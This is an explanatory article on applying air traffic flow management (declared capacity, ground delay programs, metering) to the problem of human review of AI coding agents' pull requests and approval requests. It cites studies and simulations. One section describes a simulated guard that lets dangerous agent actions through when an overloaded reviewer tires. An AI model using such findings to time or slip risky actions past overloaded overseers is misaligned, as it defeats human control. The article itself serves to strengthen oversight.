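# Matching AI agent workloads to human review capacity: methods from air traffic flow management

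## Why review runs short, and how air traffic flow management limits demand

Air traffic flow management is the practice of adjusting when and where aircraft fly so that no air traffic controller has to handle more of them than is safe. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little direction, such as writing and testing a change to software. People who supervise agents now have a similar problem to controllers, because agents can finish work faster than people can check it. Applying flow management here would mean stating how much work the available people can check, then delaying, spacing or redirecting the agents' work to stay within that limit.

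### A team whose agents outpace it

In an imaginary software team of six, each member writes instructions for agents, and each agent session ends in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the team's shared code. A team member who did not commission the change has to review it before anyone merges it.

*Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, a guide for people in this position from the code-hosting company GitHub, says that one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch and that a reviewer can get through an agent's pull request in ten minutes. The dozen is a turn of phrase, not a measurement, but it will do for an illustration. If all six team members start a dozen sessions in the morning and another dozen in the afternoon, the team has 144 pull requests to review by evening. At ten minutes each, that is 24 hours of review, or four hours per person.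 A ten-minute review is also fairly thin. The reviewer looks for weakened tests and duplicated code, follows one important path through the change from input to output, and asks for evidence on the rest. If each change needed half an hour, each person would have twelve hours of review a day.

Agents also need people while they are still running. A team may set up an agent to stop and wait for permission before it takes certain actions, such as installing a package or altering a live database. An approval request is a running agent's request for permission to take one such action. A finished pull request can sit in a queue without holding up the agent that wrote it, but an unanswered approval request stops the task partway through. One task can also produce many approval requests. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats the supervision of many agents as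 a problem of allocating scarce human attention, and accepts that some decisions should never reach a person.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites a GitHub figure that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. The paper also reviews 50 documents in which software companies, open-source maintainers and others proposed or adopted changes to how people submit and review code. Review capacity was the most commonly named problem, appearing in 35 of them. However, companies selling infrastructure or review tools wrote 22 of the documents, so the count is a better guide to what people complain about than to how many projects have the problem.

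### What happened at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a single mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The firm paid for commercial AI coding tools and did not cap their use. The paper therefore treats its estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

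Their main question was how much AI raised output. Developers who took up the tools early already produced far more than their colleagues, so a plain comparison of users with non-users would have confused the people with the tools. He and colleagues instead compared each developer with his or her own earlier months, and subtracted the change over the same period among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and a staggered one when people start at different dates, as they did here. The estimates rest on the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, of whom 451 adopted AI tools and 113 never did. The basic model is

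$$\log(y_{it}) = \alpha_i + \beta_1\,\text{Adopted}_{it} + \beta_2\,\text{Post}_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests that developer $i$ wrote in month $t$, $\alpha_i$ is that developer's own baseline, $\text{Adopted}_{it}$ equals one in months when the developer used AI tools, $\text{Post}_t$ equals one after the June 2025 announcement, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part the model leaves unexplained. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is then the average change that came with using AI. A stricter version replaces $\text{Post}_t$ with a separate term for every calendar month, which absorbs anything that affected the whole firm at once. For $\beta_1$ to be a causal effect, adopters would have had to follow the same path as their colleagues if they had never touched the tools. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports that assumption without proving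 it.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. One study attributes part of the rise to AI. Its preferred estimate, which includes the gain from accumulated practice, is a factor of 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the average increase at adoption ranges from about 14% to 42% depending on the estimator, and one of the low estimates is not statistically significant.

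He and colleagues report the figures on review as description, without this statistical analysis. The figures form a single series for the whole firm, with no comparison group. The firm's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people acting as reviewers grew to 1.5 times its level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning one with at least one comment written by a person, fell from about 39% to about 21%. Silent approvals, which have no written comment, held steady at about half of all pull requests. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to about 84%.

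If the shares and the volume start from about the same date, the number of pull requests with a substantive human review rose by a factor of about 1.7 (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39), even though their share fell. The number of reviewers grew almost as much, so the average reviewer did hardly more careful reviewing than before. The number of pull requests with no human review grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11). The median number of reviews with written comments stayed at about three a month per reviewer, while the median number of silent approvals roughly doubled. This looks like a ceiling on careful review, although it's also possible that reviewers simply found less to comment on.

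Waiting times fit the idea of a ceiling. He and colleagues timed merged pull requests from the first commit (the first saved piece of the change) to the merge. The threshold for the slowest tenth rose to about 66 hours during 2025 and then fell. Among pull requests with a substantive human review, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because more changes bypassed substantive human review, some of them through an automatic approval route that the firm introduced late in the period.

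Individual agent pull requests also took somewhat longer to review. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those the firm had labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, with no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which Zhong and colleagues counted 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed AI-generated code. The same paper cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, so the firm's experience is probably not unique.

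Developers increasingly discuss and check changes in their conversations with the agent, and all counts of this kind miss those checks because they leave no trace on the pull request. Treude and Baltes warn that researchers who rely on pull-request records may count these changes as unreviewed. Some of the 32% at He and colleagues' firm could have been checked this way, although a developer who checks their own agent's output is still not an independent reviewer.

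### What the flat revert rate shows

There is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in code quality. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, usually because the earlier ones broke something, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. They should have risen if thinner human review had let through a wave of obviously faulty code. After adjusting for how busy developers were, He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow their AI-authored changes with a bug fix than with a new feature.

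The flat revert rate is much weaker evidence about slow damage. A revert requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to one change and undo that change instead of patching it. GitHub's guide describes errors that escape this process, such as a missing permission check on a path that no test exercises. Reverts also don't measure whether the code has become harder to maintain. The share of pull requests reverted can stay low even as reverts increase, because the total is growing too. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer were up 1.4 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests. The firm never ran without review, and automated tools were checking 84% of changes by the end, so the flat rate reflects a lot of automated review combined with less human review.

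The same numbers could also support dropping human review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review cannot scale with the output of agents, that a person reading through changed lines is poorly placed to catch errors in generated code, and that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost. If that is right, teams should remove reviewers from the process rather than ration their time. GitHub's guide takes the opposite view, because reviewers know about past incidents and operating constraints that aren't recorded in the code and that agents don't know about. Limiting the flow of agent work is worth the delay only if people catch important faults that automated checks miss, at least in some kinds of change. Revert rates are too coarse to show whether they do, and none of the measurements in the documents that Treude and Baltes reviewed tested whether a new arrangement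 improves review.

He and colleagues lean towards yes. They advise firms to plan review capacity as carefully as they plan the writing of code, with targets for how many changes people review and how deeply, and to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. At the firm they studied, the official target counted merged pull requests, and people reviewed changes less deeply. Air traffic authorities instead start by determining how many aircraft controllers can handle, then limit traffic to fit.

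### Sectors, controllers and declared capacity

Authorities divide the sky into sectors, which are blocks of airspace with defined horizontal and vertical limits. One controller, or a small group, is responsible for each sector. According to 123ATC's glossary entry *control sector*, planners draw the limits to take account of the main traffic flows, the layers of altitude and the controllers' workload.

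The controller gives pilots mandatory instructions that keep aircraft safely apart. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes this as still manual work, in which software flags possible conflicts and predicts flight paths, but the controller decides what to do about them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which uses air traffic control as a worked example of human oversight, also includes handing each aircraft safely to the next sector among the controller's duties.

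Declared capacity is the number of items that a person or unit can handle per period, stated in advance and used to limit demand. In aviation, the items are aircraft entering a sector, normally counted per hour. *Asia/Pacific Regional Guidance for Assessment of Airport Capacity and Airspace Capacity* (2026), a draft from ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, repeats the definition in the international rules, which requires the number to reflect weather, staff, equipment and anything else that affects the controller's workload. The guidance identifies workload as the key factor in the capacity of busy or complex airspace. Authorities often set declared capacity at a level that leaves controllers some time for unexpected events.

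Suppose a sector has a declared capacity of 40 aircraft an hour, and flight plans would bring 55 into it between two and three o'clock. At half past two, the controller can do little except deal with the aircraft already there. Someone who sees the problem at noon has more choices, because many of those aircraft are still on the ground. Controlling current traffic and managing later flow are separate jobs, and in the United States different people do them. *Traffic Flow Management*, a page from the American pilots' association AOPA, explains that traffic management units at the control facilities report to a national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which coordinates the overall flow. *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, part of the rules of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), provides for a trigger number used to alert staff when a sector's load may start to degrade its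 service, and the staff then decide how to respond.

### Holding, metering and rerouting

Ground holding means delaying an aircraft before take-off so that it does not wait in the air. The FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* describes ground delay programs, in which the command centre gives each flight an arrival slot and subtracts the expected flying time to set its departure time. A ninety-minute flight with a 15:10 slot would depart at 13:40. For agents, ground holding would mean delaying a task before launch.

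Metering means spacing arrivals at a point by time. The FAA's *Section 25. Time‐Based Flow Management (TBFM)* describes software that gives each aircraft in a stream a time to cross a fixed point and suggests speeds that will get it there on schedule. For agents, metering would space out the approval requests that reach a person.

Rerouting means sending traffic through less busy airspace. Under the FAA's *Chapter 18. Traffic Management National, Center, and Terminal*, staff can assign a flight a different route than the one in its flight plan, before departure or in the air, to avoid congestion or bad weather. For agents, rerouting would mean sending a review to another person or to an automated check. The firm that He and colleagues describe did roughly this as its queue grew.

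All of these measures cause delay or inconvenience, and the FAA tells its traffic managers to use the least restrictive method available. The most restrictive is the ground stop, which overrides the other measures and keeps every aircraft that meets a given criterion on the ground, such as all departures to San Francisco. Traffic managers must explore alternatives before using it. For aircraft already flying, they can use airborne holding, normally when they expect the weather to improve shortly.

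The table below pairs these terms with their counterparts for agents. The last column is an analogy, because the aviation rules do not cover AI agents and nobody appears to have tested the whole set of measures on agents. The analogy is weakest where a new agent task costs almost nothing to start, where a task cannot pause partway, and where nobody knows beforehand how hard a review will be.

| Aviation term | What it means in aviation | Counterpart for AI agents (analogy) |
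|---|---|---|
| Sector | A block of airspace under one controller or a small group | The body of agent work that one reviewer or team must check |
| Controller | Keeps the aircraft in a sector safely apart | Reviewer, who checks output or approves actions |
| Traffic manager | Adjusts the flow before it reaches the sector | A person or scheduling program that decides when tasks start and where reviews go |
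| Declared capacity | Aircraft that may enter a sector per hour | Reviews or approval requests that people can handle per period |
| Ground holding | Delay before take-off | Delay before a task's launch |
| Ground stop | No departures for all flights that meet a criterion | No launches for all tasks of a given kind |
| Airborne holding | Planned waiting in the air | A pause partway through a task, at a point where its state is saved |
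| Metering | Timed spacing of arrivals at a fixed point | Timed spacing of the approval requests that reach a person |
| Rerouting | A different route, through less loaded airspace | A different reviewer, or an automated check |

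## Setting a capacity figure for human review

A team that wants to limit its agents' work to what people can check needs a number to limit it to. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions such as patent offices and courts that face a surge of AI-written submissions, gives the condition that the number has to satisfy:

$$V \times L \le C$$

Here $V$ is how many outputs need review in a period, $L$ is how long a reviewer takes to check one of them as thoroughly as the institution's standard demands, and $C$ is the total time that reviewers have in that period. When $V \times L$ is larger than $C$, either some outputs get no review or each gets a less thorough one, and more errors get through as volume rises. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis. It is hard to dispute as accounting, and most of the difficulty is in measuring $L$ and $C$ honestly.

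To get a declared capacity from it, a team counts the hours its reviewers really have, times a sample of properly done reviews, decides what share of the hours to fill, and divides. If $R$ reviewers have $H$ minutes each and the planned utilisation is $u$, the number of reviews is

$$N = \frac{u \times R \times H}{L}$$

Suppose four reviewers each have three hours a day for review, or 720 minutes in total. The team plans to fill 70% of that, or 504 minutes. If a review takes 20 minutes on average, 504 ÷ 20 gives 25.2, so the team declares a capacity of 25 reviews a day. If its agents finish 60 pull requests in a day, 35 are over the limit.

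The result depends heavily on review time. At ten minutes a review, the same team could declare a capacity of 50 reviews a day, and at thirty minutes only 16. Raising planned utilisation from 70% to 90% would add just seven reviews a day. Review time is also the easiest input to get wrong, because a reviewer under pressure can always shorten it.

### The 36-second rule

The FAA used a similar division to set the trigger number for each sector. ICAO's *Traffic Management Model for Determining Sector Capacity* gives an example in which an observer counts 20 flights in a sector during 15 minutes. The flights spend a total of 120 minutes there, so the average flight time is six minutes, or 360 seconds. The rule allots 36 seconds of the controller's attention to each aircraft, and 360 ÷ 36 gives ten aircraft. Local staff then raise or lower this number to account for factors such as terrain, military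 flights and the amount of climbing and descending traffic.

The FAA has since replaced this rule with a fuller model of controller workload, but the rule is still useful as a first attempt. In ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025), the Q&A record of a two-day event, Vern Payne, answering for the FAA, advised a control centre with no experience of such analysis to start with the simple rule and move to more sophisticated models as needed.

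The ten is best understood as the number of aircraft that one controller can have in the sector together. Each needs 36 seconds of attention at some point during its six minutes there, so a new aircraft can enter every 36 seconds while nine others are still crossing. Reviews have no equivalent of the six minutes, because a finished pull request takes none of a reviewer's attention while it sits in a queue. What carries over is the allotment of attention. A 15-minute period has room for 25 aircraft at 36 seconds each, just as 504 minutes have room for 25 reviews at 20 minutes each. (The matching 25s are a coincidence.)

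There are two accounts of where the 36 seconds came from. ICAO's *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity* assumes that sectors work best with no more than 25 aircraft in any 15 minutes, and divides 900 seconds by 25. Payne said that observers sat behind controllers with stopwatches. Both may be true, but the two methods measure different things, and a team copying them should know which one it is using. A stopwatch records only the time spent attending to an item, while dividing a whole period by the number of items handled also counts pauses, interruptions and other duties. If a team gets its 20 minutes by dividing a reviewer's afternoon by the reviews finished that afternoon, it has already allowed for interruptions, and planning to fill only 70% of the day allows for them a second time.

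The choice of sample can also change the figure considerably. *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)* (Hanson, Gulding and Afshar, 2016) applied the rule to sectors run by the Miami control centre, using data from each of seven weeks in one autumn. The result for a sector varied between weeks by 1.9 aircraft on average, and by as much as 4.6. Staff at Miami had also overruled the formula in both directions, publishing a figure of 10 aircraft for a sector where it gave 18, and 15 for another where it gave 10.6. Hanson and colleagues did not know the centre's reasons, but concluded that experienced staff were correcting for complexity that an average flight time leaves out. A review team should probably also treat its calculated figure as a first estimate to be adjusted, and sample more than one week.

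### Counting hours and timing reviews

The hours in the calculation are the ones left after meetings, incidents, breaks and the reviewers' own work with agents. A couple of weeks of calendars will give a better estimate of them than a job description. Capacity also depends on how long people can keep going. ICAO slides on the human side of capacity list fatigue, recent qualification, and whether staff must sustain the pace for one hour, two or three. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), which draws on older research into code inspection, gives a general rule that preparing for and carrying out an inspection should take no more than two hours. By that rule, the three hours in the example should be split into at least two sittings.

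The timestamps on a pull request don't record review time, which is the minutes of attention a reviewer gives it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public code repositories. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half, while the reviewers wrote fewer comments. Most of the extra hours were probably spent waiting in a queue, so a team that counted them as review time would badly understate its capacity.

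Logs can provide a rough figure. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, estimated how long radiologists spent on each colon scan from the gap between one signed report and the next. They excluded gaps under five minutes, which suggested that someone had read the scan earlier, and gaps over an hour, which suggested an interruption. The same method would work for people who do their reviews back to back. For people who review between other tasks, a timer they start and stop themselves is safer.

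To decide how many reviews to time, one can follow Saudi Arabian guidance, described by ICAO, that calls for at least 25 observations of each quantity, taken at peak traffic and from as many controllers as possible, so that one unusually quick or slow person doesn't distort the average. The calculation requires the mean because the total review time has to fit within the time available, even though individual reviews will vary widely.

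The sample should consist of agents' work, because timings from before a team adopted agents are likely to be too short. In the study *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), software practitioners complain that they have to reconstruct the intent behind AI-written code because no human author formed one and there is nobody to ask. These are opinions rather than timings, but they are consistent with He and colleagues' finding that reviews of AI-authored changes took 20% longer.

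They will also go out of date when the incoming work gets better or worse. *Effect of Pharmacy Student Peer Supervision* reports a hospital study in which pharmacists corrected lists of patients' medicines that students had prepared. This took the pharmacists 23 minutes on average, but 11 minutes when another student had already checked the list. A team that adds an automated check before human review, or switches to a different model, could see a change of that size in either direction and should time its reviews again.

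### What counts as a proper review

A team that times its reviewers while they are overloaded will record short reviews. These produce a high capacity figure, which then justifies keeping reviews short. To avoid this, the team has to write a standard for what a review must include before it times any. The standard might require reading every changed line and running the change once. The team then has to exclude from the sample any review that didn't meet the standard.

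Research on code inspection suggests that reviewers miss more errors when they read faster. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* summarises measurements by Russell, published in 1991, in which inspectors reading 150 lines an hour found errors in 3.7% of lines. At 450 lines an hour they found errors in 1.5%, and at 750 lines an hour in 0.8%. These rates work out to between five and seven errors found per hour at all three speeds, so the fastest inspectors look about as productive as the slowest. But in 750 lines of code, an inspector would find about 6 errors in one hour at the fastest speed and about 28 in five hours at the slowest. The figures are old and concern code that people wrote, and inspectors may have read faster where the code was cleaner, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, the other measurements in the summary also link faster inspection to fewer errors found,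 including one that found a 35% lower yield from "hasty" inspections.

The paper's suggested pace is 100 to 200 lines an hour, so a 20-minute review covers between 33 and 67 lines. The figure of 25 reviews a day is plausible for small changes, or for reviews that leave much of the reading to automated checks. At the suggested pace, a reviewer can't inspect every line of a change of several hundred lines in 20 minutes.

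Patent examiners are professional reviewers whose office allots them fewer hours per application after a promotion. According to research that Naito cites, promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Having less time per application seems to have made the examiners more lenient as well as less thorough.

### Why the plan should leave time empty

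At 100% utilisation the team of four could do 36 reviews a day. Suppose it declares that figure, and its agents deliver an average of 36 pull requests a day, with the number varying from day to day. On a day with 30, two hours of the reviewers' time go unused. On a day with 42, six pull requests are left over, and the next day's plan has no room for them. Because the backlog carries over but unused time doesn't, the queue tends to grow over many weeks, even though average demand equals average capacity.

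Queueing theory puts numbers on this. For a single reviewer, if pull requests arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few very long ones), the average wait before a review begins is

$$W = \frac{u}{1-u} \times L$$

With 20-minute reviews, the average wait is about 47 minutes at 70% utilisation, three hours at 90%, and more than six hours at 95%. These figures count only reviewing time, so if a reviewer works three hours a day, the wait at 90% is a full day. At 100% the queue never settles at a stable length, so the formula gives no average wait. Four reviewers sharing one queue have much shorter average waits, about 7 minutes at 70% and 39 minutes at 90%, but their queue doesn't settle at 100% either. More even arrivals would shorten all of these waits, which is one reason to control when tasks start.

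Air traffic authorities also leave time free, but for a different reason. Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* describes the simulation EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, uses to work out sector capacity. A sector reaches capacity when the simulated tasks fill 70% of the controller's time, or 42 minutes in an hour. The other 30% covers things the simulation can't count as separate tasks, such as generally watching the radar screen and recovering from effort. EUROCONTROL arrived at 70% by tuning the simulation alongside exercises with working controllers.

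Other authorities use different percentages. The FAA's current model has a threshold of 90%, or 810 seconds in every 15 minutes. Brazil and Saudi Arabia use a factor of between 40% and 60%, depending on whether controllers have surveillance of the traffic. In a Brazilian example reproduced by ICAO, aircraft take 12 minutes to cross a sector and each needs six radio exchanges of nine seconds, or 54 seconds in all. Sixty per cent of 12 minutes is 432 seconds, and 432 ÷ 54 gives eight aircraft at once. Payne said the American figure was so much higher than others because American systems automate more of the coordination between controllers, which frees their time for keeping aircraft apart. The percentages are therefore not really comparable, because each depends on which duties the model counts as work.

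The 70% figure is a borrowed starting value that nobody appears to have tested for reviewers of agent work. It is also demanding, since EUROCONTROL classes 54% to 69% as heavy load and 70% or more as overload. Twenty-five reviews of 20 minutes each take 500 of the team's 720 minutes, or 69%, so the team would be at the top of the heavy band every day it reached its limit.

### Accuracy as reviews add up

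The division treats the sixth review of the day as equal to the first. Radiology has some of the best human data on whether that is true. Obaro and colleagues examined 5,191 colon scans that seven radiologists at two hospitals had read for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. Follow-up procedures confirmed a polyp or cancer in 12.3% of scans that were a radiologist's first of the day and in 7.6% of those that were the fifth or later, a drop of about 40%. When the radiologists reported something, follow-up proved them right about 90% of the time, however many scans they had already read. The most likely explanation is that they missed more as the day went on.

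Radiologists who read more slowly than their colleagues also found somewhat more, but speed doesn't seem to explain the whole decline. At one hospital the average time per normal scan fell from 19.9 minutes for the first of the day to 16.4 for the fifth and later ones. At the other it stayed the same, yet Obaro and colleagues report a consistent effect of sequence at both. The data are observational, and urgent cases may sometimes have gone to the front of the list, although both hospitals normally read scans in date order. The paper recommends at least 20 minutes per scan and a break after four. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites separate estimates that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of an omission by 25%, and that errors increase when a radiologist reads more than 20 body scans in a day.

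Searching a scan for polyps is a different job from checking a change to software, so the 40% shouldn't go into a capacity formula. The finding still suggests setting a limit per person as well as per team. Twenty-five reviews among four people is about six each, which a reviewer could do in two sittings of three. If two people are away and the others try to do all 25, each has 12 or 13.

The closest evidence on human review of agents' code is the study by Yu and colleagues, who put each person's reviews in chronological order and divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The size of the pull requests hardly changed, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories went down. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this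 better than justified trust. They did not measure code quality, however, and agents improved during 2025, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved. The change also came with months of experience rather than with the number of reviews in a day, so if habit is the cause, a daily limit may not prevent it.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the effect of load on approval requests. The study uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. A guard, a program that screens an agent's actions, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the guard escalates the rest to a reviewer.

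The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the load reaches a set capacity, and then gets worse with each further one. After $\ell$ escalations, with capacity $C$ (here a number of actions, not minutes), the reviewer's reliability is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

With a capacity of 25, reliability is 100% up to the 25th action, then falls by two percentage points per action until it reaches its floor of 20% at the 65th. Turan then varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through, counting both those the guard never escalated and those the tired reviewer approved.

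| Reviewer's capacity (actions) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at the best share | Dangerous actions that pass when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, 42% of dangerous actions pass at the best escalation rate. When the reviewer sees every action, 57% pass, because harmless requests use up attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous ones.

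No human reviewers took part in the study. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and says that the result follows from that assumption. The labels are one person's judgement. To estimate how far other people would agree with each other, Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different temperaments, and they reached only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The simulation also makes the generous assumption that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. It shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way, but not whether they do or after how many requests.

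It also does not show that demand should stop at the capacity figure. Sixty-four per cent of 125 actions is 80, more than three times the capacity of 25. Escalating that many was still worthwhile because the guard could otherwise only let the actions run, and even an exhausted reviewer in this model stops a fifth of the dangerous ones. Flow management adds the option of waiting. If the reviewer recovered overnight, a team could spread the 125 actions over five days, at 25 a day, and the reviewer would be fully reliable for all of them. This is an inference from the formula, because Turan modelled neither delay nor recovery.

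### Stating the period and the conditions

A figure of 25 on its own is easy to misuse. It would be better for the team in the example to include the conditions behind it, so that readers can see when it stops applying, with a statement such as "25 reviews per working day, by four reviewers with three hours each, for agents' pull requests to one product, at an average of 20 minutes per review under the written checklist, after the automated tests have passed."

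The limit should cover a period short enough that a rush of work would exceed it. If all 25 pull requests arrive at four in the afternoon, the team is within its daily limit but still can't review them all that day. While all four people are reviewing, 42 minutes of work from each gives 168 minutes an hour, enough for about eight reviews. The team can declare that as an hourly limit alongside the daily one.

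Different kinds of work use the same minutes. Sixty approval requests at two minutes each would take 120 of the 504 planned minutes and leave time for 19 reviews instead of 25. A pull request that comes back after rework counts as another review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends capacity thresholds for each reviewer, risk tier and period, so that a large number of minor changes can't use up the time meant for dangerous ones.

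Aviation keeps separate long-term and daily capacity figures. Payne described declared capacity as the figure authorities set once a season or once a year for a controller of average skill, and operational capacity as that figure adjusted for weather, broken equipment and whoever is on shift. If one of the four reviewers is ill, the day's figure drops to 18. The declared figure changes only after a new round of timing. The FAA re-evaluates capacity after significant changes to procedures or equipment. Payne advised setting capacity conservatively while the effect of a change is still unknown, then raising it with experience. A team that has just given its agents a new model could therefore lower its figure until it has timed about 25 more reviews.

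After setting a capacity figure, the team needs to decide in advance how to respond when demand exceeds it. The options given in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* are to slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones, or add reviewers.

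## Holding agent tasks before they start

When agents are about to finish more work than reviewers can check, it is usually easiest to delay work that no agent has started. It has used no resources yet, and the person who asked for it can still change or withdraw it. Similarly, when bad weather reduces the number of aircraft that can land at an airport, air traffic managers use a ground delay program to hold some of the flights bound for it at their departure airports.

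### How a ground delay program works

Software first forecasts arrivals by combining airline schedules with flight plans. In an example from NBAA, the American trade association for business aviation, 47 aircraft are due at Newark in one hour, but the airport can accept only 32. The acceptance rate depends on the weather, the runways in use and the navigation equipment. Under the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), an older edition of its operating rules, staff at the national command centre discuss the rate with the affected control facilities, and with airlines where appropriate, before deciding whether to start a program.

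The command centre then divides the available landings into slots. At 32 landings an hour, there is a slot about every 113 seconds. Flights take the slots in order of scheduled arrival, so the 33rd flight moves into the next hour and delays the flights due then. These delays continue until the excess has cleared.

Using scheduled times instead of the latest estimates removed an incentive for airlines to hide delays. Jensen (1999), in *Analysis of the Impact of Collaborative Ground Delay Programs*, describes the earlier method, which ranked flights by estimated arrival. If an airline reported that a flight was running late, the flight could lose its place and then suffer the program's delay on top of its own. Unreported delays made the forecast worse. Under the newer method, known as ration by schedule, an airline can report a delay without losing the slot.

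The slot sets the take-off time, and the crew must leave within five minutes of it, early or late. Otherwise controllers must get a new time from the command centre, and the flight may wait longer.

If an airline cancels a flight, it can move another of its flights into the slot. FAA software also looks for slots likely to go unused, moves other flights earlier to fill them and shifts the gaps later, which NBAA calls adaptive compression. This works better with early notice. Ball, Vossen and Hoffman (2001) found in *Analysis of Demand Uncertainty Effects in Ground Delay Programs* that cancellations became known an hour and a half sooner, on average, after the FAA and the airlines adopted new procedures for sharing information.

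The command centre revises the program as weather and traffic change, and cancels it when the delays are no longer needed. The 2014 rules require a plan for releasing the held flights at that point. If the flights all left at once, they could recreate the original problem.

### Turning the procedure into a launch queue

A launch queue for agents needs a forecast of when each task will need review. Records of past tasks can supply one. If an agent usually takes 30 minutes to fix a certain kind of bug, a fix launched at 10:00 will probably need a reviewer at 10:30. The team adds up these forecasts for each hour and compares the total with its hourly limit, which was eight reviews for the four reviewers in the earlier example. If 12 tasks would finish between ten and eleven o'clock, four of them need later slots. For each task,

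$$\text{launch time} = \text{review slot} - \text{expected run time}$$

so a 30-minute task with a review slot at 11:20 would launch at 10:50.

Airlines' experience suggests ordering the queue by when each task was requested. People would have a reason to give optimistic forecasts if tasks with short forecasts went first, and a reason not to correct a forecast if doing so lost them their place. A task that has already waited for its slot should also keep it. The FAA has a similar rule that protects aircraft with an assigned departure time from most further delays.

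When somebody withdraws a task, the program running the queue could offer the review slot to that person's other tasks first, then move other people's tasks earlier. But only a task that can finish in time can use the slot, so a 30-minute task would miss an 11:00 slot that comes free at 10:40. AVweb's *Holding Improves Efficiency?*, an older article for pilots, explains that an aircraft waiting hundreds of miles away can't fill a landing slot that opens in the next few minutes, so controllers look for aircraft held at nearby airports. A team could likewise keep a few short tasks ready to launch.

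The team would revise the launch times whenever a reviewer left, a task ran late or the forecasts proved wrong. It would change only the times of tasks still in the queue, just as a ground delay program exempts aircraft already in the air.

### The costs of waiting and of holding too long

Operations researchers have worked on ground delays since at least 1987, when Amedeo Odoni published a paper on the flow management problem. *Solving Optimally the Static Ground-Holding Policy Problem in Air Traffic Control* (1993) describes the problem as deciding which aircraft to hold on the ground and for how long. Waiting on the ground is cheaper and safer than waiting in the air, where aircraft burn fuel and crowd the airspace around the airport. If managers knew the airport's future capacity, they could have all the waiting happen on the ground.

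Since they don't know it, *The Static Stochastic Ground Holding Problem with Aggregate Demands* works with several possible levels of capacity and a probability for each. In a simplified version of such a model, managers choose the holds that minimise

$$c_g G + c_a \sum_s p_s A_s$$

where $G$ is the total ground delay, $A_s$ is the airborne delay that will follow if scenario $s$ comes about, $p_s$ is the probability of that scenario, and $c_g$ and $c_a$ are the costs of an hour's delay on the ground and in the air.

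Suppose managers have to decide whether to hold one flight for an hour because of fog. If they hold it, the cost is $c_g$ whatever happens. If they release it, it will land without delay if the fog clears, but circle for an hour at a cost of $c_a$ if the fog persists. With a probability $p$ that the fog clears in time, holding is cheaper when

$$c_g < (1-p)\,c_a$$

If an hour in the air costs three times as much as an hour on the ground, managers should hold the flight unless the chance that the fog will clear is above two-thirds. This rule ignores the landing slot that goes unused if the fog clears early while the flight is still being held.

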